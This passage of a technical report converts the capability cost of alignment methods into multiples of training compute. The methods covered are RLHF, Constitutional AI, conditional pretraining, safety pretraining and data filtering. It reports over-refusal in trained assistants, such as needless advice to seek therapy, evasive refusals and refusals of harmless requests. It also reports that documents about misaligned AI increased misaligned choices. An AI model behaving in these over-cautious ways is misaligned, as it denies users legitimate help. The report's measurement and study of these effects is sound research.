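The team measured the prompt's effect on capability by running the same tests with and without it. On two sets of Python exercises, HumanEval and QuixBugs, the two largest models did better with the prompt and small ones did worse, as the first section reported. The small models probably did worse because the thousands of words of conversation before each exercise confused them.

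In a third test, Lambada, models predict the last word of a passage from a novel. The prompt lowered scores slightly, by about the same amount at every model size. This drop may have little to do with alignment, because changing the layout of the passages altered the scores much more than the prompt did.

A long prompt takes up context space and compute every time the model runs. Askell and colleagues therefore also trained models to match, without the prompt, the predictions a model makes with it, which they call context distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt would instead teach the model to reproduce it. For example, a model given the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list predicts the list again. Distillation lowered performance on Lambada by the same small amount.

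### Helpful and harmless training at seven sizes

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) started from the distilled models. Crowdworkers, people paid online for short tasks, talked to a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful one. The main data set had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons. The team trained a reward model, which it called a preference model, on both and then applied RLHF.

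Unlike OpenAI with PPO-ptx, Bai and colleagues mixed no pretraining text into RLHF. They also set the penalty for drifting from the starting model so low that they thought it might be unnecessary. The RLHF run was small compared with pretraining. It used about 506,000 prompts and limited each response to 128 tokens, so the responses totaled at most 65 million tokens, or 0.02% of the pretraining text (calculated here). This total excludes the text of the prompts, the preference models, and the distillation step, which used another 350 million tokens, or 0.09%.

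The models came in seven sizes, with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues list 400 billion pretraining tokens for every size, so training compute is proportional to parameter count within this family. They report compute ranging from 3.0 × 10¹⁹ operations for the smallest model to 1.2 × 10²³ for the largest.

Bai and colleagues compared the trained models with plain language models of the same size on seven benchmarks:

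- MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic subjects
- Lambada
- HellaSwag
- OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions
- ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions
- TriviaQA, a test of factual recall

Small models scored worse after alignment training, a drop the team calls a severe alignment tax. With no examples in the prompt, the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA. With examples, their average score was about the same as before training.

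These results look better than OpenAI's, where RLHF without pretraining text seriously damaged the largest GPT-3's performance. The choice of tests may explain part of the difference, because Anthropic's list has no translation tests and no reading tests like SQuADv2 or DROP, where GPT-3 lost the most. It can't explain all of the difference, because both lists include HellaSwag, on which RLHF alone lowered the largest GPT-3's score by about 4 points while Anthropic's large models gained.

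### Placing the models on the untreated curve

Bai and colleagues graph the benchmark averages against model size, which gives the baseline curve needed to convert score changes into compute multiples, but they don't tabulate the values. Their description shows whether each multiple is above or below 1. Its size depends on how far training moved a model's score towards that of the next untreated model. The table gives sample values of m for two such distances, calculated here rather than measured.

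| Parameters | Effect of RLHF, zero-shot | m if the score moved a quarter of the way | m if it moved halfway | m, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | Loss | 0.74 | 0.54 | Not stated |
| 13 billion | Gain | 1.4 | 2.0 | About 1 |
| 52 billion | Gain | 1.4 | 2.0 | About 1 |

The next model below the 2.7-billion-parameter model has 810 million parameters and used 3.4 times less compute. The next model above the 13-billion-parameter model has 52 billion parameters and used 4 times more compute. There is no untreated model above 52 billion parameters, so the last row extends the line between the two largest models and is less certain than the others.

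Like the largest GPT-3, the 52-billion-parameter model was trained on too little text for its size, only 8 tokens per parameter. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a better balance of model size and training text would have achieved the same improvement in loss over the 13-billion-parameter model with 2.8 times the smaller model's compute instead of 4 times. A score halfway between the two models would then mean an m of about 1.7 (calculated here).

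The change of sign doesn't depend on any of these corrections, but it may depend on how the experiment was set up. Nearly all the conversations came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models learned from comparisons between replies quite unlike their own. Bai and colleagues mention this as a possible reason the larger models did better. They also found small models harder to train stably. Small models tend to forget more during fine-tuning, which could produce the same pattern.

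For multiple-choice tests, Bai and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones. Scores on some tests therefore rose suddenly with model size, though they warn that this appearance may be misleading. Compute multiples are also unreliable near a sudden rise, because a model just below it can gain many points from a small change.

### New abilities or better use of old ones

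RLHF may improve large models' performance by giving them abilities that would otherwise take more pretraining to acquire, or by making them better at recognizing what kind of answer is wanted. A few solved examples in the prompt also show what kind of answer is wanted. If RLHF had added ability, some of the gain should remain when models with and without RLHF both get those examples. On average it disappears, which favours the second explanation.

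This isn't conclusive, because RLHF could have added some ability while making the models worse at learning from examples. Gains and losses could also cancel out in the average over seven tests. But the programming results suggest the same conclusion.

Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python code and gave them the usual RLHF on ordinary conversation. The crowdworkers had never been told to test programming, and the conversations contained hardly any code. RLHF nonetheless raised the large models' scores on HumanEval, though it lowered the small models' scores. The team attributes the gain to better instruction-following, since the models can't have learned much programming from this data.

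They also compared RLHF with a prompt that included a couple of coding examples. The prompt improved the code model without RLHF slightly more than RLHF did. As with GPT-3's few-shot prompt, this suggests that the model already had the ability before RLHF.

RLHF improved the 52-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score at every k up to 100, where k is the number of programs the model writes for each exercise and an exercise counts as solved if any of them works. The improvement held even after the team chose the best sampling settings for each model separately. If RLHF only made a model choose its best existing answer more often, it should help most when k is 1 and little when k is 100, so the result could suggest new ability. However, the prompt also helped at many values of k. Better understanding of the task can raise the score even at large k, because a model that misunderstands what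 it is supposed to write can fail a hundred times in a row.

Bai and colleagues also ask whether RLHF only concentrates the model on a subset of what it could already do. During much of RLHF, the reward rose in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and picking the best of several answers from an unchanged model gives a similar curve. They suggest that training may be doing no more than this while the relation holds, but they call the question subtle and perhaps ill-defined, and the curve alone can't settle it.

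RLHF also drew out less of the models' existing ability than it might have. A model that fully understood its instructions should do as well without examples in its prompt as a model without RLHF does with them. Bai and colleagues say their models were very far from this. Even on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, RLHF closed a bit less than half of the gap between performance with no examples and with 50. It also gave the code models no advantage when the prompt contained faulty code to continue.

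The choice of metric can change whether RLHF appears to help or hurt capability. On answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, the RLHF models had a higher loss than the code models without RLHF, although they were better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones. Matching loss would give m below 1 for models that write better programs, which illustrates why loss is a poor measure of ability after RLHF.

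These results support a dividend above 1 for large models when a user gives no examples, and an m close to 1 for ability. A developer can count the dividend as a commercial benefit, but it doesn't replace pretraining compute for a customer who already writes good prompts.

### Constitutional AI

Training for harmlessness made models less helpful in a way the benchmarks didn't measure. When the crowdworkers judged only helpfulness, they preferred models trained for helpfulness alone to those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Early versions trained for both often told users to seek therapy when they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how they collected data. A refusal such as "I can't answer that" is harmless and easy to learn. Crowdworkers in the provocation task always chose the worse reply, so the data contained few examples of a good response to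 a harmful request.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) was partly an attempt to fix this. It replaced the human judgements of harm with a list of 16 written principles, called the constitution. The method has two stages.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to produce harmful text. It is then prompted to criticise its answer using one of the principles, picked at random, and to rewrite it. For example, when asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app, then noted that this would be an invasion of privacy, and finally advised against breaking in. The team generated four rounds of criticism and revision for each of about 183,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revised answers and the helpful model's answers to about 135,000 ordinary requests.

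The second stage is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model generates two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model, given a principle, estimates which answer fits it better. These estimates replace the crowdworkers' choices in training the preference model. The rest is the same as in RLHF. People still judge helpfulness, so only the harmlessness training does without human labels.

In one variant, the judging model reasoned in writing before it chose. This made its estimates close to certain, and the trained model's responses became more extreme. Limiting the estimates to between 40% and 60% gave better results.

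The resulting models were almost never evasive and usually explained their objections. But too much training made them harsh, or led them to add stock reassurances to most answers to hostile prompts. The first stage also showed signs of a trade-off, since with each round of revision the answers scored higher on a preference model trained on harmlessness and lower on one trained on helpfulness.

### How Elo scores work

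Bai and colleagues compare the constitutional models with earlier ones mainly by Elo scores, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Crowdworkers talk with two models at once and choose the reply they prefer at each turn, and a program finds the set of scores that best predicts their choices. If one model's score is Δ points higher than another's, it should win this share of comparisons:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

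A model with a 100-point Elo lead over another is expected to win 64% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same number to every score doesn't change the predicted win rates.

To convert such a difference into compute, we need a baseline curve of Elo score against compute. Askell and colleagues published win rates between models of five sizes, all with the 4,600-word prompt. We fitted the scores in the table to those win rates, assuming an equal number of comparisons for every pair, and set the smallest model's score to zero.

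| Parameters | Pretraining operations | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| 197 million | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 0 |
| 810 million | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 108 |
| 2.7 billion | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 172 |
| 13 billion | 3.0 × 10²² | 288 |
| 52 billion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 302 |

The score rises by about 160 points for every tenfold increase in compute up to 13 billion parameters, then almost stops rising. Askell and colleagues think the two largest models differ in capability, but that the crowdworkers, who had only simple instructions and a reason to work quickly, couldn't tell them apart.

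Reading horizontally from the treated model's score to the straight part of this curve gives:

m = 10^(Δ/160)

where Δ is the treated model's score minus the baseline's. Context distillation provides an example with published numbers. The distilled 13-billion-parameter model won 46% of its comparisons with the prompted model of the same size, which puts it 28 points lower and gives an m of about 0.7. The distilled 52-billion-parameter model also won 46%. But a score 28 points below the prompted 52-billion-parameter model is lower than that of the 13-billion-parameter one, so reading from the measured curve gives an m of about 0.2. The same preference rate translates into a loss of 30% or 80% of the compute (all calculated here), mostly because of a flat stretch that may say more about the raters than about the models.

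### Helpful-only against constitutional models

The constitutional models in the main comparison have 52 billion parameters, the size at which the curve is flattest. Bai and colleagues report that these models were significantly more harmless than the RLHF models and not much less helpful. When the judging used written reasoning, the models became slightly less helpful and slightly more harmless still. The scores, like the earlier benchmark averages, are graphed without a table of values, so the table below converts a range of possible leads of a helpful-only model over a constitutional one into multiples of training compute. All of its figures are this report's own calculations.

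| Helpfulness gap | Constitutional model's win rate | m on the straight line | m on the measured curve at 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 49% | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| 25 points | 46% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 50 points | 43% | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 100 points | 36% | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The straight line is the better choice if the score would have kept rising with better raters instead of reaching a plateau. The measured curve describes how these raters would have scored a smaller model. For a gap of 25 points, the two methods differ by a factor of more than three.

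Random error is large as well. The team collected 10,274 helpfulness comparisons among 24 versions of its models, so each version appeared in about 860 on average. That gives a standard error of about 17 points for the difference between two versions (calculated here, treating the matches as nearly even). On the straight line, an error that size changes m by a factor of about 1.3.

Both columns also use a curve from a different experiment. The constitutional models started from improved pretrained models, and a different company supplied the crowdworkers. Even between the first two Anthropic papers, the gaps in Elo score between model sizes shrank. Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in how the models' words were sampled, and perhaps partly to crowdworkers getting used to better models. If the gaps were also smaller in the constitutional experiment, the baseline rises by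 less than 160 points for every tenfold increase, and the true penalties are larger than the table suggests.

The ranking of models can depend on the conversations used to compare them. In the helpful-harmless study, professional writers wrote exemplary dialogues, and crowdworkers compared the writers' replies with those of two models. The model trained for both goals beat the writers 56% of the time, and the helpful-only model 51%. This implies that the model trained for both goals led by about 35 points, or an m of 1.65 relative to helpful-only training (calculated here). But the helpful-only model was ahead when the two were compared directly on helpfulness. Bai and colleagues think the results differed because the writers' prompts were unlike the crowdworkers' usual conversations.

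A multiple derived from Elo scores should be read as a measure of lost helpfulness, as judged by particular crowdworkers, rather than lost benchmark ability. The raters seldom checked facts and often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. They agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time. A model that became more cautious or preachy would lose points even if its abilities were unchanged, and one that got worse at mathematics might lose none if nobody asked it to calculate. The scores do measure something developers care about, but a penalty of 0.7 in helpfulness can't be added to or compared with a penalty of 0.7 on MMLU.

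### Later models trained on written principles

More recent work on constitutions does include benchmark scores, and the reported losses are small. *C3AI* (2025) trained models on two sets of principles derived from Anthropic's and found that both models were safer than the baseline and scored higher on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If the baseline improves with compute on these tests, m is above 1, but we can't tell how far above from the direction alone.

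*Open Character Training* (2025) used a constitutional method to give models a personality. Scores on five benchmarks changed little after training for a "loving" persona and one concerned with human flourishing. Only a deliberately misaligned persona showed notable losses, which were largest on tests of factual recall. TriviaQA, the exception in Anthropic's results, also tests recall, so this kind of benchmark seems worth including in any measurement of the tax. The other personas' scores may have changed little partly because the training used LoRA, which limits how much the model can change.

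Developers can also apply the principles when the model answers, without changing its parameters. *Reflect* (2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which had to consider several principles while reasoning through each problem. Accuracy on GSM8K did not change, and accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 2 points. OpenAI hasn't published the model's training compute, so the accuracy changes can't be converted into a multiple. The extra reasoning also uses more compute every time the model runs, which m doesn't include.

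A low capability cost matters less if the model learns only part of the constitution. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examined models trained on a written charter of seven rules between pretraining and fine-tuning. The fine-tuning examples covered only five of the rules. Models followed those five fully whether or not they had seen the charter, so fine-tuning alone was enough to teach those rules. On the other two, training on the charter raised compliance from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Results at other sizes were similarly weak. Comparing the capability cost of this method with that of constitutional AI would require first bringing both to the same level of compliance, as Canale proposes.

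### Newer comparisons across sizes

Few recent studies repeat Anthropic's experiment, which applied one alignment method to models of many sizes and tested them on standard benchmarks. The closest is a second experiment by Canale, on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It measured how many training examples each size needed to reach a fixed target, such as giving risky answers to at most 5% of questions about power-seeking and similar dispositions. A run counted as successful only if the model's MMLU score stayed within 2 points of its starting score.

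The smallest model lost capability as it was corrected, and it met the target in only one of six runs on truthfulness and risky dispositions. In a repeat with the Qwen3 family, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, never met the target. Larger models reached these targets with fewer examples and stayed within the 2-point limit. That limit still allows a noticeable penalty: on the Qwen2.5 curve from the previous section, a loss of 1.5 points at 7 billion parameters gave an m of 0.86, and a loss of 2 points would give about 0.82 (calculated here).

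These results agree with Anthropic's in direction, but the problem appears at around half a billion parameters instead of 10 billion. The methods are too different for an exact comparison, since Canale trained small add-ons to correct one behavior at a time. Still, the results are a reason not to treat 10 billion parameters as a general threshold.

Differences between model families can outweigh the effect of size. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compared six base models with their chat versions on specialist knowledge and found that the base models generally did better. The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B scored lower than their base versions in every field. Qwen2 1.5B lost less despite being much smaller, as did Llama 3.1 8B, and both sometimes improved.

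Some effects of alignment training change clearly with model size but still can't be converted into a multiple of training compute. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measures how far models fall short of the uncertainty found in professional writers' stories. Instruction-tuned models fall further short than base models, a difference the paper calls an alignment tax. On the paper's main measure, this tax shrinks steadily with size in the OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Gemma 3 families, which together span 4 to 32 billion parameters. But the base models' shortfall hardly changes with size, so no realistic amount of extra or missing pretraining would make a base model resemble a tuned one on this measure.

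## Pretraining with human feedback

RLHF and constitutional training both start from a model that has already learned to imitate its pretraining text, including insults, private phone numbers and badly written code. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used feedback during pretraining instead. Its best method made a small model's output about 13 times less toxic by a classifier's estimate, and scores on language tests barely changed. The published numbers suggest a compute multiple near 1 for language and below 1 for writing code, but they aren't enough to calculate either exactly.

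### Scoring the training text

A program scores every sentence or line of the pretraining text before training starts. Korbak and colleagues tried this on three tasks:

- For toxicity, a classifier called Detoxify estimates the probability that a sentence is rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion.
- For personal information, a program called Scrubadub counts names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character.
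- For code style, a checker counts violations of PEP 8, the style guide for the programming language Python.

Only the first task involves much human feedback in the usual sense, because Detoxify was trained on labelled comments. The other two rely mostly on fixed rules.

The models had 124 million parameters, the same as the smallest GPT-2, and each trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The text came from the Pile, a public collection of documents, or from Python files on GitHub. Training each model took about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of what GPT-3 took (calculated here).

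### Five ways to use the scores

Ordinary pretraining maximises the log-probability of each token in the text, whatever the text contains. Korbak and colleagues compared it with five alternatives:

- Filtering drops the documents with the worst average scores and trains normally on the rest.
- Conditional training keeps all the text but puts a control token, meaning "good" or "bad", in front of each sentence or line.
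- Unlikelihood training treats good segments normally. On bad ones it maximises α × log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so the model learns to make that token less likely.
- Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's contribution by exp(R/β), where R is its score, so that better text counts for more.
- Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting the score that the model predicted, so a segment counts for more only if it is better than expected.

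The constants α and β set how strongly the scores influence training.

With conditional training, the model learns to predict both kinds of text and to tell them apart. It can still learn facts and grammar from a toxic paragraph that filtering would have removed. When someone uses the model, the prompt begins with the "good" token, and the software stops the model from writing control tokens.

In replies to their LessWrong summary, *Pretraining language models with human preferences*, the researchers say they marked only about the safest 5% of sentences as good, so most of the "bad" text was harmless. For filtering, they kept the best 25% of documents and trained on them four times to reach the same number of tokens.

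### The fall in undesired output

The team generated 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same programs that had labelled the training text. The average probability of toxicity was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the model trained conditionally. Scores for conditional training and filtering were still falling when training ended, so more text might have lowered them further. Filtering did better than conditional training only on code style.

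Korbak and colleagues also had InstructGPT write prompts designed to provoke bad output. In each of ten rounds, they gave it some of the most successful earlier prompts as examples. On toxicity and personal information, the conditional model's scores stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. But every model's scores kept getting worse without levelling off.

These results share a weakness with InstructGPT's preference score. The toxicity scores used in training and in the final evaluation both came from Detoxify, so a model that learned to write toxic text the classifier misses would score as well as one that had become less toxic.

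### Distance from GPT-3

To measure capability, the team estimated how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, using the KL divergence:

distance = average of log(p_GPT-3(x) / p_model(x))

The average is over 4,096 texts x, each up to 64 tokens long, generated by GPT-3. For the code models, a 12-billion-parameter version of Codex, OpenAI's programming model, replaced GPT-3.

The difference between two models' distances from GPT-3 equals the difference between their losses on text by GPT-3, because GPT-3's own probabilities cancel out. The checkpoint method can therefore use this distance. With a single model size, we calculate m by taking the number of tokens the ordinary model had seen when it was as far from GPT-3 as the finished treated model, and dividing it by 3.3 billion.

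In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak and colleagues plot these distances over training but don't give the values, so only the direction is certain. Models trained with feedback tend to end up further from GPT-3 than ordinary ones, which puts m below 1. On toxicity, conditional training stayed closer to GPT-3 than any other feedback method, so its m is higher than filtering's.

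Hoffmann and colleagues' formula gives an idea of the possible sizes. For a model trained on 3.3 billion tokens, it predicts how much less training text would raise the loss by a given amount. The table applies it to a range of possible gaps in distance, assuming every sample is 64 tokens long. All the values were calculated for this report rather than measured.

| Extra distance from GPT-3, per sample | Extra loss per token | m |
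|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.156 | 0.56 |

The same table serves for conditional training and for filtering, since both used the same model size and number of tokens.

The released models would narrow the range only a little. The ordinary toxicity run (*goofy_pasteur* on Hugging Face) was set to save a copy every 25,354 steps out of about 50,354, which gives one intermediate copy near the halfway point. Measuring the distance at that copy would show whether m is above or below 0.5. The team also had a copy at 90% of training, which could show whether m is above 0.9.

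Even an exact ratio would be subject to two opposing biases. The learning rate was still at about half its maximum at the halfway checkpoint, which makes m too high. The measure makes m too low because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, it favours models trained the way GPT-3 was. Some of GPT-3's samples are presumably toxic, and a model that has learned to avoid such text will give them a low probability, so its distance from GPT-3 grows even if it has lost no ability.

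Conditional training also slightly reduces the amount of real text the model sees. The settings on the Hugging Face page for the conditional toxicity run, *hungry_saha*, list the same total number of tokens as the ordinary run, so the control tokens replaced some of the text. If sentences average 20 tokens, the model saw about 5% less text (calculated here), which alone would lower m to roughly 0.95.

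### GLUE and other tests

GLUE is a set of language tests that researchers fine-tune a model on before scoring it. The tests include judging whether a sentence is grammatical and whether one statement follows from another. The model doesn't generate text, so the scores mostly reflect what it learned in pretraining, not its style. Korbak and colleagues used eight of the tests, repeated the fine-tuning three times, and left out the code models.

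| Pretraining method | Average GLUE score, toxicity | Average GLUE score, personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training lost 0.7 points on one task and gained 0.4 on the other, which looks more like chance than a real effect. The team pretrained each model only once, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between runs. Filtering lost points on both tasks, as one might expect from a model that saw a quarter as many different documents.

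A rough conversion is possible because Korbak and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-2 of the same size, which scored 76.0. It had more training, but they don't say how much. If it was trained on ten times as much text, the average of the two tasks gives an m of 0.92 for conditional training and 0.59 for filtering. If it was trained on a hundred times as much, the values are 0.84 and 0.35 (all four are my calculations). GPT-2 was also trained on different text, so I trust the order of the two methods more than the values themselves.

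The two weighted methods may have scored poorly on toxicity mainly because they were trained with fewer updates. The team chose the batch size separately for each method, and on toxicity both ended up with batches 16 times larger than the ordinary model's, which meant one-sixteenth as many updates. On personal information, where every method used the same batch size, advantage-weighted regression scored slightly above ordinary pretraining.

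Two further tests needed no fine-tuning. Conditional training did slightly better than ordinary pretraining on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, but worse on HumanEval, a set of Python exercises. Only filtering matched ordinary pretraining on HumanEval, and only when the models had 100 attempts at each exercise. A model with conditional training on code therefore has an m below 1, but the study tested only one model size, so its results can't show how far below.

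### Feedback from the start or at the end

Most developers add feedback after pretraining, so Korbak and colleagues tested that too. They trained models normally for 50% or 90% of the tokens and used feedback for the rest. Even 10% of the tokens is a much larger share than fine-tuning usually gets.

Feedback introduced late in training worked less well on every task. For personal information, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. The paper describes early feedback as two to three times as effective as feedback in the last tenth, but these scores give a ratio of 1.8. After ten rounds of hostile prompts, the model with early feedback leaked as much personal information as the model with late feedback did after one.

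The researchers' explanation, which they call the Fresh Start Hypothesis, is that a model learns good behavior more easily than it forgets bad behavior, though they admit they don't have strong evidence for it. Larger models forget their training data less, so if the hypothesis is right, the advantage of early feedback should grow with scale.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to late feedback. A model that first meets the control tokens during fine-tuning gets worse for about 100 million tokens, which is a third of the shorter fine-tuning period. The researchers also left out RLHF, because their attempts at it did not perform as well as supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore cannot show whether conditional pretraining would beat the kind of training that produced InstructGPT. The researchers expect conditional pretraining to need more data than RLHF to produce a usable assistant,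 and suggest using it to reduce the amount of RLHF needed.

### What the labels cost

Scoring the text for toxicity added about a third to the compute of a training run (calculated here), because Detoxify is as large as the models in this study but runs only a forward pass on the text. Rule-based checks for personal information and code style took far less compute.

The compute used for scoring, as a share of training compute, falls quickly as the model being trained gets larger. With the same classifier, it would be about 2.4% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.6% for one with 7 billion (calculated here). A reader of *pretraining language models with human preferences* estimated the share at about 10%, assuming the previous generation's model does the scoring. That estimate is right if the older model has 30% as many parameters as the new one.

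Developers can also reuse the scores in later runs, whereas RLHF requires scoring new answers each time. They may not need to label all the data. Korbak and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2, which got good results on toxicity with control tokens in a fraction of its pretraining data.

### Safety pretraining

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, took the idea to a model with 1.7 billion parameters, called SafeLM. They first gave web text a safety score from 0 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful, and then used the scores in several ways:

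- A language model rewrote potentially harmful text to explain its context and risks. A caption for a postcard of a lynching, for instance, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. This produced 100 billion tokens.
- Text with a score of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons.
- Some of those dialogues became articles with a moral lesson.
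- A tag marked harmful passages, much like the "bad" token in conditional training. When SafeLM writes, a search procedure steers it away from continuations that make the tag likely.

The share of attacks that got a harmful answer fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Maini and colleagues report no loss on standard benchmarks, though SafeLM refused somewhat more harmless requests. No loss means m is about 1 or higher, but ruling out a small penalty would require scores from untreated models of a second size or from checkpoints of the baseline. The steering also uses compute each time the model runs, which m doesn't include.

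Scoring and rewriting the data took a lot of compute for a model this small. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters did part of the scoring. If it read all 600 billion tokens that the team filtered, that took 8.4 × 10²¹ operations, enough to train SafeLM on about 820 billion tokens. Writing the 100 billion new tokens with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took another 1.6 × 10²¹ operations, not counting the text it had to read. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens, the two steps together would take only 4% of pretraining compute (all compute figures calculated here). The team has released the rewritten text, so others can use it without generating it again.

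*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) introduces the same kinds of rewritten text, refusals and tags at different points in pretraining, then measures how often attacks succeed after instruction tuning. Calculating a compute multiple would also require capability scores for each starting point.

### Suppressing toxic text or keeping it

Developers still filter pretraining text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal details. Beam's developers also trained a second model separately on safety, then merged it with the main one by distillation. To isolate the filter's effect on capabilities, they would have to train a copy of Beam on unfiltered text, with everything else the same.

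*IF-GUIDE* (2025) takes a more selective approach that targets single tokens. It uses influence functions, which estimate how much each piece of training data contributes to a given behavior, to find the tokens that make a model toxic, and then suppresses their effect during training. This reduced toxicity by up to a factor of 10 compared with an untreated model, and up to a factor of 3 compared with methods such as DPO.

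Influence functions need gradients, which take as much compute per parameter as training does, so the researchers used a model with 7.5 times fewer parameters. One pass over all the training text with that model would take about 13% of pretraining compute (calculated here), not counting any further work on the gradients. The reductions in toxicity alone aren't enough to calculate m.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues against removing toxic text at all. The researchers pretrained models on C4, a fairly clean collection of web pages, mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, an abusive forum. Models trained on a larger share of 4chan text were more toxic at first, but less toxic than the others after the researchers steered them all away from toxicity. Probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal state, also detected toxicity more accurately in these models.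 A model that represents toxicity clearly is probably easier to steer away from it.

This fits with the success of conditional training, which also keeps the bad text and teaches the model to recognise it. The paper calls its answer to the filtering question "definitive", which is too strong because it compared only one clean source with one extreme one. The answer also applies only if someone steers the model, since anyone who uses the pretrained model directly gets the more toxic version.

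The paper reports no harm to downstream performance. Expressing that result as a multiple of training compute would require scores from models trained on clean text at two or more levels of compute. Keeping the toxic text requires no labelling, so the steering is the only ongoing overhead.

### Text about well-behaved AI

Developers can also add new text instead of scoring the text they already have. As the first section described, Tice and colleagues added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and the model then chose misaligned options far less often. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the model choose misaligned options more often. Later training to turn the model into an assistant weakened both effects but did not remove them.

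The loss of at most 4 benchmark points can't be converted exactly to m without a baseline curve. In the worst case, a full 4-point loss, m would be 0.40 if 100 times more compute raised the average score by 20 points, and 0.54 if it raised the score by 30 points (calculated here).

Training on the documents took about 1% of pretraining compute, but generating them may have taken more. If a model with 70 billion parameters generated all 5.5 billion tokens, that would add about 3.4% (calculated here). The figure would be lower if training repeated documents, and it is proportional to the size of the model that generated them.

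## Filtering hazardous data out of pretraining

Some developers filter pretraining text so that a model never learns dangerous facts, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. These filters limit a model's knowledge, unlike toxicity filters, which change the language it uses. The best-measured example is a small model trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles. On biology, it performed like an ordinary model trained with about 5% of the compute. On culture, geography and history, it performed like one trained with 10% more. The gain came from the text that replaced the biology articles, so it depends on the developer having other text to use.

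### Removed and retained domains

Measuring a filter's effect takes at least two compute multiples, one for the knowledge the developer wants to keep out (the removed domain) and one for everything else (the retained domain). The developer wants a tiny m in the removed domain, while m in the retained domain measures the unintended loss of performance. Averaging the two would hide the difference between a 99% penalty on weapons research, which is a success, and a 99% penalty on history, which would be a serious failure.

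The capability loss in the retained domain also needs to be measured separately for each subject, because filtering does the most harm to subjects close to the target. Filtering out medicine is likely to reduce a model's ability in biology more than in philosophy.

Most of the multiples in this section are for harmless stand-ins for hazardous topics, such as medicine or ordinary biology, because models small enough to train repeatedly can't do anything dangerous. The multiples also cover only what a model learned in training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that filtered models could still answer questions about hazardous biology when the prompt contained a passage with the answer.

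### Filtering documents, tokens or parameters

Document filtering is the simplest method. A classifier scores each document for the topic, and the developer drops those that score above a chosen threshold. This discards some unrelated text. When Rathi and Radford filtered medicine out of educational web pages, their classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Document filtering also leaves some medical text in, since about 77% of all the documents contained at least one medical token.

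Token filtering classifies each token in context, so "virus" counts as medical in a passage about influenza but not in one about computer security. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens, but its predictions of them are left out of the training loss. Token removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Masking keeps the surrounding sentences intact, but the model may learn some medicine from context.

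Selective gradient masking (SGTM) lets the model read everything and confines the unwanted topic to parameters that the developer later deletes. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of every layer for biology, about 1.7% of the model's parameters in all (calculated here). What happened next depended on the article:

- For an article labelled as biology, the model used all its parameters to make predictions, but the training program adjusted only the reserved ones.
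- For a tenth of the other articles, the program switched the reserved part off, so that the model learned to manage without it.
- For the remaining articles, training proceeded as usual and could adjust every parameter.

After training, the team set the reserved parameters to zero.

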